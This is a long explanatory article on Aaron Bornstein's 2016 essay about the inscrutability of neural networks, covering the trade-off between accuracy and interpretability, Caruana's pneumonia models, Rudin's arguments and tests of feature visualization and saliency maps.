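# Aaron Bornstein's "Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?" (2016) and the dispute over opaque neural networks

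## What did the essay argue, and whom did it quote?

*Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) is an essay by the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein about neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, and why their builders struggle to explain how the networks reach their answers. The science magazine Nautilus published it on 29 August 2016, in its issue on learning. Bornstein was then a researcher at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, where he studied how people use memories to make decisions. UC Irvine's *New faculty feature* (2019) records his move from Princeton to an assistant professorship in cognitive sciences at Irvine.

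The essay combines reporting with an argument. Bornstein asked computer scientists and a philosopher whether anyone could explain what a trained network does, and whether anyone needed to. Their answers differ, and they disagree even about what would count as an explanation.

### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network consists of many simple connected units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each input by a weight, a number that sets how strongly that input counts, then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 0.7, which this function leaves unchanged, so the neuron puts out 0.7. Neurons are arranged in layers. The bottom layer receives the data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each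 later layer receives the outputs of the layer below. The numbers at the top stand for possible answers, such as "cat" or "dog". A "deep" network has many layers between the bottom and the top, which engineers call hidden layers.

To set the weights, engineers feed the network examples for which they already know the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network's output moves closer to that answer. David Berreby gave the example of handwriting in a 2015 Nautilus article, which his website lists as *When the Algorithm Says Your Dog is an Umbrella*. After training on thousands of labelled examples of the letter "d", a network can recognise a "d" that was not among them, although no programmer wrote a rule for the letter. This means that when the network mislabels something, there is no list of criteria to check for the fault. Davide Castelvecchi's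 *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), a feature for the journal Nature that Scientific American reprinted, describes another difficulty: whatever a network has learned is spread over the strengths of many connections, rather than kept in one place like a phone number in a database.

Bornstein's example is AlexNet, a deep network that sorts photographs into categories as fine as Shih Tzu and Pomeranian. It has more than 60 million weights. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Bornstein that to claim some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". Reading one weight per second, without sleeping, would take almost two years and would not by itself explain how the network works.

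The essay rests on a distinction between *what* a network does and *how* or *why* it does it. A network is a computer program, so its owner can know everything about what it does, down to the last multiplication, but still be able to say very little about how or why. Bornstein later uses "what" and "why" in a different sense without noting the change. He writes that modern machine learning offers a choice between knowing accurately what will happen and knowing, less accurately, why it will happen. This second "why" is about the world rather than the program. An insurer might know exactly which entries in a customer's record led a model to predict a claim without knowing what causes claims.

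### From the insurer to the panel

The essay opens with Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, who had built a neural network to find patterns in a large insurance corporation's customer records. He could not explain it to the client, whose staff had no training in machine learning, and Bornstein adds that training might not have helped them. So Malioutov also offered a less accurate model made of rules, which he could describe in simple terms. The client chose the rules, although Bornstein describes the company as mathematically sophisticated and says every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. "They could relate to [it] more," Malioutov said.

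The story is weak evidence because Malioutov is its only source, and the essay omits the company's name and how much accuracy the client gave up. The client reportedly valued intuition, and nobody suggests that the rules had revealed a fault in the network. The case does show that a paying customer may accept a less accurate model to get a readable one, but not whether the customer was right to do so.

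Bornstein illustrates the danger of an unreadable model with a hospital study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which human-readable rules exposed a misleading pattern about asthma patients. Malioutov warned that without such rules "you could accidentally kill people". Bornstein also notes that the European Union had proposed a "right to explanation" without defining it. He describes a chart by David Gunning, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, that shows deep networks as the most accurate and least understandable of current methods.

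The middle of the essay describes researchers who hope to avoid that choice by experimenting on the trained network. They probe its parts, vary its inputs and remove pieces to see how the rest compensates. Yosinski had found a neuron that responded to faces, and Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech had recorded which parts of a picture a network used to answer questions. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University was unconvinced. For problems such as vision, she said, "Interpretations are completely within the eye of the beholder."

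Bornstein, who works in neuroscience himself, writes that researchers who scan human brains face the same complaint. He quotes a 2014 review by the cognitive neuroscientist Martha Farah on the worry that brain images are "more researcher inventions than researcher observations". (Bornstein lists the review as "Brain images, babies, and bathwater: Critiquing critiques of functional neuroimaging", a title that suggests Farah was weighing this worry and not simply endorsing it.) From the parallel he infers that the obstacles may be inherent in studying intelligence, whether in brains or machines. This is a big leap, because two fields that both name a part after the pictures it responds to could share a weakness of method that has nothing to do with intelligence.

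Bornstein then considers whether interpretability is desirable at all. Zachary Lipton of the University of California, San Diego had argued in a 2015 blog post that with enormous datasets researchers could instead "place faith in empirical success". Bornstein counters with a circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University evolved using software in 1996. It worked almost perfectly until Thompson moved the design to other components. Bornstein also cites the view of Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora that engineers cannot repair or adapt a network they cannot understand.

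Bornstein then asks whether "interpretability" is what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had argued that the term covers several distinct ideas. Minsky (1998), in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, used the phrase for words such as "consciousness" and "memory", which group many different processes under one name and so make them look like a single thing. He estimated that "consciousness" covered perhaps 40 or 50 mechanisms.

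Bornstein adds that many of the researchers he spoke to hoped theorists would unlock the suitcase and find a single set of laws inside, something like Newton's *Principia*. This nearly reverses Minsky's metaphor, in which an open suitcase holds many separate things. Minsky accused psychologists of "Physics Envy" for seeking a few basic laws of the mind, and assumed that any theory of knowledge that fits into a few concise statements is almost surely wrong. In the same talk, he also anticipated the AlexNet problem. He imagined a cap that would show its wearer what every neuron in the brain was doing, and remarked that the display would make no sense to anyone if it were too detailed.

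The essay ends at a workshop on human interpretability in New York on 23 June 2016, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Malioutov had organised it with two colleagues. At the close, a panel of presenters tried to define "interpretability", and each gave a different answer. After some discussion they seemed to agree that an interpretable model has to be simple, but they disagreed again when asked to define "simple". The suggested definitions were the model that uses the fewest features (items of input, such as a patient's age), the model that draws the sharpest distinctions, and the smallest program.

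In practice, a model with fewer features can be longer. A table that gives a separate risk for every year of a patient's age uses one feature but has about a hundred entries, while a score that adds one point for each of ten symptoms uses ten features and fits on one line. Which is simpler depends on what the reader wants to do with it. The panel ended without settling the matter, and the essay closes with Malioutov's remark, "Simplicity is not so simple."

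### Who holds what

The table gives each person's post at the time and the view that Bornstein reports.

| Person | Post in 2016 | View in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Malioutov | Research scientist, IBM | An unreadable model can hide a deadly error, and some clients will trade accuracy for a model they can follow |
| Rich Caruana | Researcher, Microsoft Research | If readable rules picked up a dangerous pattern, the neural networks had certainly learned it too |
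| David Gunning | Programme manager, DARPA | The more accurate kinds of model are the harder ones to understand |
| Jason Yosinski | Computer scientist, Cornell University and the company Geometric Intelligence | Researchers can study a trained network in the way they study animals |
| Cynthia Rudin | Professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering, Duke University | A complex model permits many explanations after the fact; where lives are at stake, build one that people can read |
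| Dhruv Batra | Assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, Virginia Tech | Networks pick up facts about their dataset, and users who do not know how a network works cannot know how it will fail |
| Zachary Lipton | Machine-learning researcher, University of California, San Diego | The demand for interpretability is unclear, and meeting it could hold models back |
| Sanjeev Arora | Professor of computer science, Princeton University | People need to understand a network's parts in order to correct it and to use it in new settings |
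| Massimo Pigliucci | Professor of philosophy, City University of New York | "Understanding" may have many partly distinct meanings, with no single theory behind them |

Of the nine, Caruana and Lipton appear through their writings, Gunning appears through a chart, and Malioutov, Yosinski, Rudin, Batra and Arora talk to Bornstein directly.

The people Bornstein quotes disagree about whether, how and why to understand neural networks, so they don't divide simply into those who want to understand them and those who are content to use them. Rudin builds readable models for prison sentencing and medical diagnosis, though Bornstein does not show her offering one for photographs. Malioutov builds both readable and opaque models and lets the client choose. Yosinski and Batra both accept the opaque network as given, but Yosinski studies its internal structure, while Batra, who says of that structure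 that "people smarter than me have worked on it", tests its behaviour from outside. Lipton questions the demand for interpretability. Arora wants understanding mainly so that engineers can find the part that failed and change it, rather than for reasons of trust or curiosity. Pigliucci expects that if understanding comes, it may look more like evolutionary biology than physics, and Bornstein ends with the similar thought that interpretability "may emerge piecemeal".

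Some of these positions are compatible. Arora's need for repair is a reason to do research like Yosinski's, and Pigliucci is guessing what that research will find. The disagreements are over narrower questions. Rudin and Yosinski disagree about whether anyone can check an explanation made after training, and Lipton and Arora disagree about how much weight to give success on the available data.

Two views in the essay are not attributed to anyone by name. One is the hope for a *Principia* of learning, which Bornstein attributes to "many of the researchers I spoke to". The other is in the line under the headline, which reads "some insist interpretation is impossible". Nobody in the essay insists on this. The closest it comes is a remark that some people, whom Bornstein does not identify, think a definition of transparency might be impossible.

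A good part of the essay's material came from a one-day workshop on interpretability. Been Kim, Malioutov and Kush Varshney edited the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), which include Lipton's paper, the study from Batra's group and a paper on the European right to explanation. Caruana was an invited speaker. Because the people at the workshop already thought interpretability was important, the range of opinion in the essay is a poor guide to how machine-learning researchers in general were divided. ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists Kim and Varshney as panelists at the following year's workshop, and at NeurIPS (2017), another large machine-learning conference, Caruana moderated a panel that included Lipton.

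### Other writing of the time, and the replies

Nautilus had already published an article on the subject in 2015, in which Berreby described the strange mistakes that networks make. Jeff Clune of the University of Wyoming, with Anh Nguyen and Yosinski, had produced images that a successful network labelled "starfish" and "cheetah" with at least 99.6 per cent confidence, though people saw only wavy lines and something like television static. When Dileep George, cofounder of the AI firm Vicarious, pointed an unrelated phone app at the wavy lines, it also reported a starfish. Berreby dwells on how alien such judgments are, while Bornstein asks what would count as understanding them. But Clune had already expressed something close to the piecemeal view to Berreby. He said researchers had "an Alan Greenspan level of understanding" of networks, similar to an economist's grasp of the economy, and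 lacked the kind of understanding a physicist has.

Castelvecchi's feature appeared on 5 October 2016, about five weeks after Bornstein's essay, and quotes none of the nine people in the table. It opens in 1991 with Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student whose self-driving Humvee swerved at a bridge because its network had been using roadside grass as a guide. Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge favours methods that report their own reasoning. Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford works backwards from trained networks to the images that fit them. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine is not very worried, because people trust their brains without knowing how brains work. Castelvecchi used different sources and found a similar range of opinion, which is some reassurance that the range in Bornstein's essay was not just a product of the workshop.

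The replies that can be traced came from blogs about the philosophy of mind. In September 2016 the blogger at Conscious Entities called the essay interesting and its problem old, saying that networks that learn for themselves had always been a bit inscrutable but now worked well enough for it to matter. The blogger proposed adding a module that would track a network's activity and report on it in broad terms, and wondered whether this began to resemble consciousness. Readers objected to the comparison with brains. One thought that the obscurity of a deterministic program should not be grouped with that of a living mind, and another thought that the "neural" in "neural network" was a coincidence of language.

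The novelist and blogger R. Scott Bakker, by contrast, found the essay "fascinating" in *On the Interpretation of Artificial Souls* (2016). He used it to argue that networks are hard to interpret for the same reason that philosophers have long struggled to explain how thoughts can be *about* anything. Neither blog is evidence that the essay changed what machine-learning researchers did.

Bornstein does not seem to have commented publicly on the essay since. He returned to Nautilus on 5 December 2017 with *Are Algorithms Building the New Infrastructure of Racism?*, which does not mention the earlier piece but is more hopeful on a related point. It lists, as one benefit of large datasets, that people can now analyse the logic of decisions numerically. Its main example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists compared the software's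 scores with public records from one Florida county and found that its errors overstated the risk for black defendants and understated it for white ones. They did this using only scores and outcomes, without an account of how the program worked inside.

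## Must a model lose accuracy to be understandable?

Bornstein uses the hospital study to show the danger of an unreadable model, but he leaves out its evidence that a readable model can be about as accurate. That evidence bears on whether people who want to understand a model must accept less accurate predictions, as Malioutov's insurance client agreed to do.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest to hospital. Rich Caruana worked on the project, and his 2015 paper with Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describes what happened to the project's most accurate model, a neural network.

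Other researchers on the project were training a program that learns if-then rules. It learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern was in the records. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that scored them as low-risk could therefore lead doctors to send them home without the treatment that had made their risk low.

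Bornstein's account in Nautilus is more definite than the paper he cites. In his essay the rule instructs doctors to send asthmatic patients home, whereas in the paper it only lowers the estimate of their risk. He describes intensive care for these patients as "hospital policy", but in the paper it is only what usually happened. He also writes that they "almost never" develop severe complications, though the paper gives no figure for how well they did. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is more tentative still. The project's doctors considered the rule and said it was probably a true pattern, partly because people with asthma watch their breathing and reach a doctor sooner. None of these accounts measures how much of the effect came from intensive care. Whether the explanation is intensive care or seeing a doctor sooner, the rule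 is a dangerous guide to admissions.

The network had learned from the same records, so Caruana and colleagues were certain that it had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to fix that, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients. But the project rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home too. The project instead used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

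An earlier paper from the project, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), shows how the problem arose. The researchers used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. All of them were inpatients, so the records could not show how anyone would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Asthmatic patients are a counterexample. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption, but the researchers considered it unethical. They do not mention the asthma rule in the paper, though they already list the "black-box nature" of neural networks as a weakness.

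### A model that adds up curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a newer version of a method that statisticians invented in the 1980s, the generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM gives each input its own curve and adds up the readings. The version in the paper, called GA2M, also has terms for some pairs of inputs:

log odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

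The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the model converts them to a probability at the end. Each *f* is a curve that the training program fits to the data. A doctor can view it as a plot, where higher means more risk. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. The program fits the single curves first, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that would improve the predictions. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs and shows them as heat maps, so the whole model can be viewed as 56 pictures.

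If the baseline is −2.2, the starting risk is about 10 per cent. Being 86 years old adds roughly 0.35, so if every other term is zero, the total is −1.85, or a risk of 13.6 per cent. If the patient also has asthma, and the asthma plot gives a value of −0.3 (a made-up number), the risk falls to 10.4 per cent. A doctor who looks at the plot can see that it wrongly lowers the risk. Setting the asthma value to zero brings the risk back to 13.6 per cent, and changing it to +0.3 raises the risk to 17.5 per cent. Neither change affects the other plots.

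It is better to train the model with asthma included, so that the asthma plot absorbs the misleading effect, and then edit the plot than to delete asthma from the records and retrain. A model retrained without asthma could attach part of the effect to another input, such as wheezing, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input can change the remaining curves in this way. But the edited value is a doctor's judgement, because the records contain no better number than zero, and zero would mean that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors do not believe.

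The plots also showed patterns that the 1990s researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate plot had an odd shape, and they found that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120 because the database stored normal rates as zero.

Finding a fault this way takes a reader who knows enough medicine to be surprised, so a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably go unnoticed. The curves also show correlations, not causes. Caruana and colleagues could not say whether a small jump in risk at age 67 came from retirement, a change of insurance or chance. Whether a true pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for patients' care would want to keep the asthma effect.

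### How much accuracy was at stake?

Such models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives Caruana and colleagues' results, rounded to three decimal places, for predicting which pneumonia patients would die and, in a second task, which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost are opaque methods that typically combine many decision trees.

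| Model | Kind | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M | readable | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| GAM | readable | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| LogitBoost | opaque | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forests | opaque | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | readable | 0.843 | 0.752 |

These results leave out the 1990s network, but Caruana and colleagues write that it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia deaths. That puts it near 0.86, level with the GA2M or slightly above. Caruana said in 2017 that the new model was as accurate as the best networks the project had trained on these data. Bornstein cites this paper to show the danger of opacity, then tells his readers that interpretability may reduce accuracy, without mentioning that the paper's readable model roughly matched the network. In his defence, the project did not have this model when it made its choice, and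 Caruana and colleagues open their paper by saying that accuracy and intelligibility often conflict.

They also mention a much wider gap on another set of pneumonia patients, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures appear to come from Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, who tested eleven models on 686 patients. The outcome was death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. The full results suggest that the gap came from a problem with this one logistic regression model. Its score fell from 0.829 when trained on 800 cases to 0.774 when trained on 1,601, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing inputs was the cause. On the same test, the rule learner and a "simple Bayes" model both scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than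 the network's 0.863. Like a GAM, the simple Bayes model amounts to adding up one score per finding.

Small differences can still matter when a disease is common. In the same 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues calculated that following the network's recommendations could save American hospitals almost $1.5 billion a year. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home 280, and five patients in each group had a bad outcome. But 132 of those 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers assumed that they would have done just as well at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma, and it is hard to find out where else it fails when the model is unreadable.

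The 30-day task shows a limit of the readable model. The task had 3,956 inputs, and the GA2M had more than 4,000 terms. It performed about as well as LogitBoost, but 4,000 plots are too many for anyone to study. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms for one patient at a time and read the six that added most to the risk. One patient's list was mostly cancer drugs, which suggested a cancer that was responding badly to treatment. A doctor can check a list like that, but finding another rule like the asthma one among thousands of plots is much harder, even though each plot is easy to read.

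### The chart without data

Bornstein relies on the chart by DARPA's David Gunning as evidence of a general conflict between accuracy and understanding. It plots learning performance against explainability, with deep learning and decision trees at opposite ends and other methods between them. The caption in Nautilus presents this as a finding: "Deep learning is both the most accurate and the least interpretable."

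No experiment produced the chart, and its axes have no units. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides about the research programme that the chart was meant to promote, labels the explainability axis "notional". Cynthia Rudin, who appears in the essay as a critic of explanations made after training, reprints the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018 preprint; journal version 2019). Her caption calls it "a fictional depiction" of the trade-off. She asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

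Rudin's claim is narrower than her paper's title. She argues that for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables whose columns stand for things like age or number of arrests, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains, which a chart comparing methods on one fixed dataset leaves out, came when her team could read a model, notice a fault in the data and fix it.

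Rudin also cites a 2018 contest on credit risk, in which the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. She and her colleagues entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. It won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the readable and the opaque entries. She also cites COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending. On the Florida data it did about as well as three rules, which predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

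COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network, though, because experts designed it and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret model need not be better than a public one, but it is weaker evidence on whether complexity improves accuracy. Rudin has better evidence on that question: standard machine-learning methods also did not clearly beat understandable ones at predicting reoffending. Complexity can even lower accuracy in use. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, independently, about 73 per cent of forms will contain a mistake.

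Gunning had drawn the chart to set a target for DARPA's programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed for models that were easier to explain and still performed well. The slides list three strategies, which were to change deep networks so that they learn explainable features, to build more structured models that people can read, and to fit a readable model to the behaviour of an opaque one. Eleven teams took part, including one with Dhruv Batra, whom Bornstein had interviewed.

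Rudin rejects the last strategy for high-stakes decisions. If a readable copy matched the opaque model exactly, the opaque model would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the copy's predictions are wrong in some cases. A copy can also match the model's predictions while relying on different factors. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which in American data are correlated with race. A copy that used race might imitate it well, but a judge relying on the copy would wrongly conclude that the model had marked someone as dangerous for being black. This is a strong argument against treating the copy as the model's reasoning. It does not show that approximate summaries are useless, and Rudin would accept them if people stopped calling them explanations.

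DARPA planned to judge its teams largely by whether explanations satisfied users, helped them predict what the system would do, improved their decisions and led them to trust it to the right degree. When the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues described its goal in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A programme can achieve that without showing whether the chart was right. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would test the chart one case at a time.

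### Why there may be a readable model to find

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Because a dataset is finite, many different models may fit it almost equally well. She calls the models that come close to the best accuracy on a dataset its *Rashomon set*, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that a simpler one can approximate closely enough to belong to the set too.

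The pneumonia records fit the first half of this argument well. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues compared eight kinds of model on the 14,199 patients, and the error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from the others would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients. But the models made different mistakes. When five of them each listed the 40 per cent of patients they ranked most likely to survive, 53 patients who died were on at least one list. Only seven of those were on all five lists, and 21 were on just one.

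The second half is less secure, because a collection of models can be large and varied and still contain only complicated ones. Rudin qualifies these steps with "probably" and "often", and treats the existence of readable models across many fields as a prediction of the theory. Her experience supports that prediction, since she writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. But she has worked mostly on health, criminal justice, energy and credit, where the data tend to come as tables.

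Even if a good readable model exists, finding it can be hard. Rudin's method for rule lists searches for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. The number of possible lists is enormous, and the program that found the three arrest rules relies on theorems that let it skip most of them. It took less than a minute on the Florida data. The formula also settles, for one kind of model, the question that defeated Malioutov's panel: simple means few rules. And it does contain a trade-off, because λ is the amount of training accuracy that the user will give up for a shorter list. What Rudin disputes is that the price is usually high.

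The comparisons that she and Caruana rely on date from 2018 or earlier. They are good evidence that the chart was wrong about many tabular datasets of that time, but they don't show how readable models compare with the best opaque ones in 2026.

### Images, sound and language

A photograph is also a table of numbers, but its columns mean nothing by themselves. A GAM for photographs would have a curve for the brightness of each pixel, and no single curve would help much in recognizing a dog, because a dog can appear anywhere in the picture and in any light. Sound has the same difficulty. Words do have meanings, but a sentence's meaning depends on their order and on combinations of far more than two. In all these cases the model has to build meaningful features from the raw input, which the layers of a deep network do.

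Rudin accepts much of this. She writes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, that interpretability is much harder to define there, and that using fewer pixels would not make a model more readable. In 2016 she had told Bornstein that interpretations in vision were in the eye of the beholder. By 2018 she was helping to build networks that she hoped would avoid this problem.

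Her group's design adds a special layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer picks out pieces of the training photographs as *prototypes* for each category, such as the typical head of a blue jay. The network scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, then adds up the weighted scores for each category and chooses the category with the highest total. A user can see which pieces the network matched and how much each match counted. Rudin stresses that the network actually uses these matches to reach its answer, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. She reports that the networks were about as accurate as the ones they started from, though harder to train.

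This makes the last step readable, but the layers below it, which determine what counts as a resemblance, are still an ordinary deep network. Rudin's example is a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow with four matched prototypes. She writes that the first "seems to be" comparing the bird's head and that the last "seems to" consider its abdomen and leg. A person still has to look at the matching patches and guess what similarity led the network to match them.

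## Can a trained network be understood after the fact?

Jason Yosinski tries to explain layers like the lower ones in Rudin's bird network, where a person can only guess what counts as a resemblance. He takes an already trained network and works out what its individual neurons respond to.

### The face neuron

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presented the software that Bornstein describes. It displays the activity of a network very similar to AlexNet as the network processes live video from a webcam. The "face neuron", number 151 of 256 in the fifth layer, is actually 169 copies of one neuron, all with the same weights, each covering a different part of the picture. The software shows them as a 13-by-13 grid that lights up wherever a face appears. The network had no category for faces, so nobody had trained it to find them.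 Yosinski and colleagues think it learned to do so because faces help it recognize other categories.

A webcam only shows how a neuron responds to things somebody thought of holding up. The nine training photographs that excited the face neuron most were all of people, for instance, though it also responds to cats and lions. So the software has a second tool, which constructs a picture for the neuron from scratch. This is called feature visualization, and it looks for

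the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's response to the image and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. The search starts from random static. For every pixel, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the neuron's response, and by how much. Training a network uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. In practice Yosinski and colleagues apply the penalty by altering the picture directly after each step:

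x ← r(x + η × slope of a at x)

where η is the size of the step and r is an operation such as a slight blur.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both at 0.5, and the neuron's response is three times the first minus the second, which gives 1. Following the slope with η at 0.1 raises the first pixel to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.4, and the response rises to 2. If the penalty r then shrinks both pixels by 10 per cent, to 0.72 and 0.36, they become less extreme but the response falls to 1.8. Yosinski and colleagues used four such operations: shrinking all the values, blurring, and blanking out the faintest pixels and those that contributed least to the response.

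### How much of the picture comes from the penalty?

Without a penalty, the search usually ends in noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows a penalty-free image for the "bell pepper" output of a network like AlexNet. The image looks like nothing recognisable, but the network classifies it as a bell pepper. In the earlier *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), the search continued until the network was 99.99 per cent confident of the chosen category, and most of the images were still unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made them easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence. So the ghostly faces in Nautilus, which Bornstein calls "a kind of artificial ideal", are ideal only among the images the penalty allows.

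Bornstein's description of the unpenalised image as "pure static" is a little strong. When the same researchers evolved images by mutating individual pixels, which does produce something like television static, they reached 99 per cent confidence for only 45 of 1,000 categories, even after 20,000 generations. But they easily found unrecognisable images of some kind. Their leading explanation is that a classifier only has to divide the space of possible images into regions. The region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the part containing photographs of lions, and training gives the network no guidance on the rest.

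This makes it hard to say what a recognisable picture proves. In Yosinski's favour, blurring and shrinking contain no information about faces or gorillas, so the shape of a gorilla must come from the network. But the researchers also had to decide how strongly to apply each operation. They tried 300 random combinations of strengths, looked at the results, and kept four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. *I know it when I see it* (2017), a paper on visualization and intuition, calls the penalty another act of interpretation, made before anyone interprets the image.

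Later methods made the problem worse in one respect. Nguyen and Yosinski's group searched only among images that a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, could generate. The results look much more like photographs, but the second network has learned what photographs look like, so realism is no longer good evidence about the network under study.

### Rudin's objection, and two ways to test it

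Cynthia Rudin complained to Bornstein that many explanations can fit what a complex model does. "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" she asked. Yosinski's results give her some support. Another neuron in his network's fifth layer responds most strongly to dog faces, but it also responds to flowers on a blanket. The nine photographs that excite it most include no flowers, so someone who looked only at those would have called it a dog neuron. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), also from Yosinski's group, addresses this by starting the search from several different average photographs, which produces several pictures for one neuron. These are more informative than a single picture, but the observer still has to decide what they have in common.

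Researchers can test part of the objection. If an explanation describes a particular network, wrecking the network should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using maps that highlight the pixels of a photograph that supposedly mattered to the network's answer. Been Kim, one of the organisers of Malioutov's 2016 workshop, was on the team. The team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the top down, until nothing of the training was left, and redrew the maps after each step.

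The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. Two simpler methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed the test. The most worrying results were in between. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. A person looking at the map would have noticed little wrong, although its positive and negative values were no longer related to the original ones.

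In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in any photograph without using a neural network. People accept the outlines as an explanation because they would have looked at the object themselves.

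These tests support Rudin against some methods but not others, and passing them doesn't show that a method is accurate, since a map can depend on the network and still misdescribe it. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem with feature visualizations like Yosinski's. By adding a "fooling circuit" to a network, they made its visualizations show arbitrary pictures without changing how it behaved on ordinary photographs. That required deliberate tampering, but they also examined an unaltered image network, Inception-V1, and found that visualizations for its last layer were processed along very different paths from photographs through the first two-thirds of the layers. Such visualizations are therefore doubtful evidence of what a neuron does with photographs.

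### Where the question-answering networks looked

Dhruv Batra's group studied where networks look in an image rather than how they work internally. In Bornstein's account, the group's network moves "virtual eyes" around a picture and answers questions "about as accurately as the best humans". When asked whether a window has drapes, it looks for a bed and ignores the window.

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), the paper he cites, differs from his account in several ways. It studied two existing networks, one from another group and one that Batra had helped to build. Each network gives every region of the picture a weight, and these weights form its attention map. It does not look at one region after another until it has enough information. The networks answered 58.9 and 62.1 per cent of questions correctly, while people who saw the original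 pictures got 80 per cent, so the claim about the best humans is wrong by a wide margin. The drapes and the bed do not appear in the main text of the paper or of its workshop version. Bornstein interviewed Batra, and the example may have come from that conversation.

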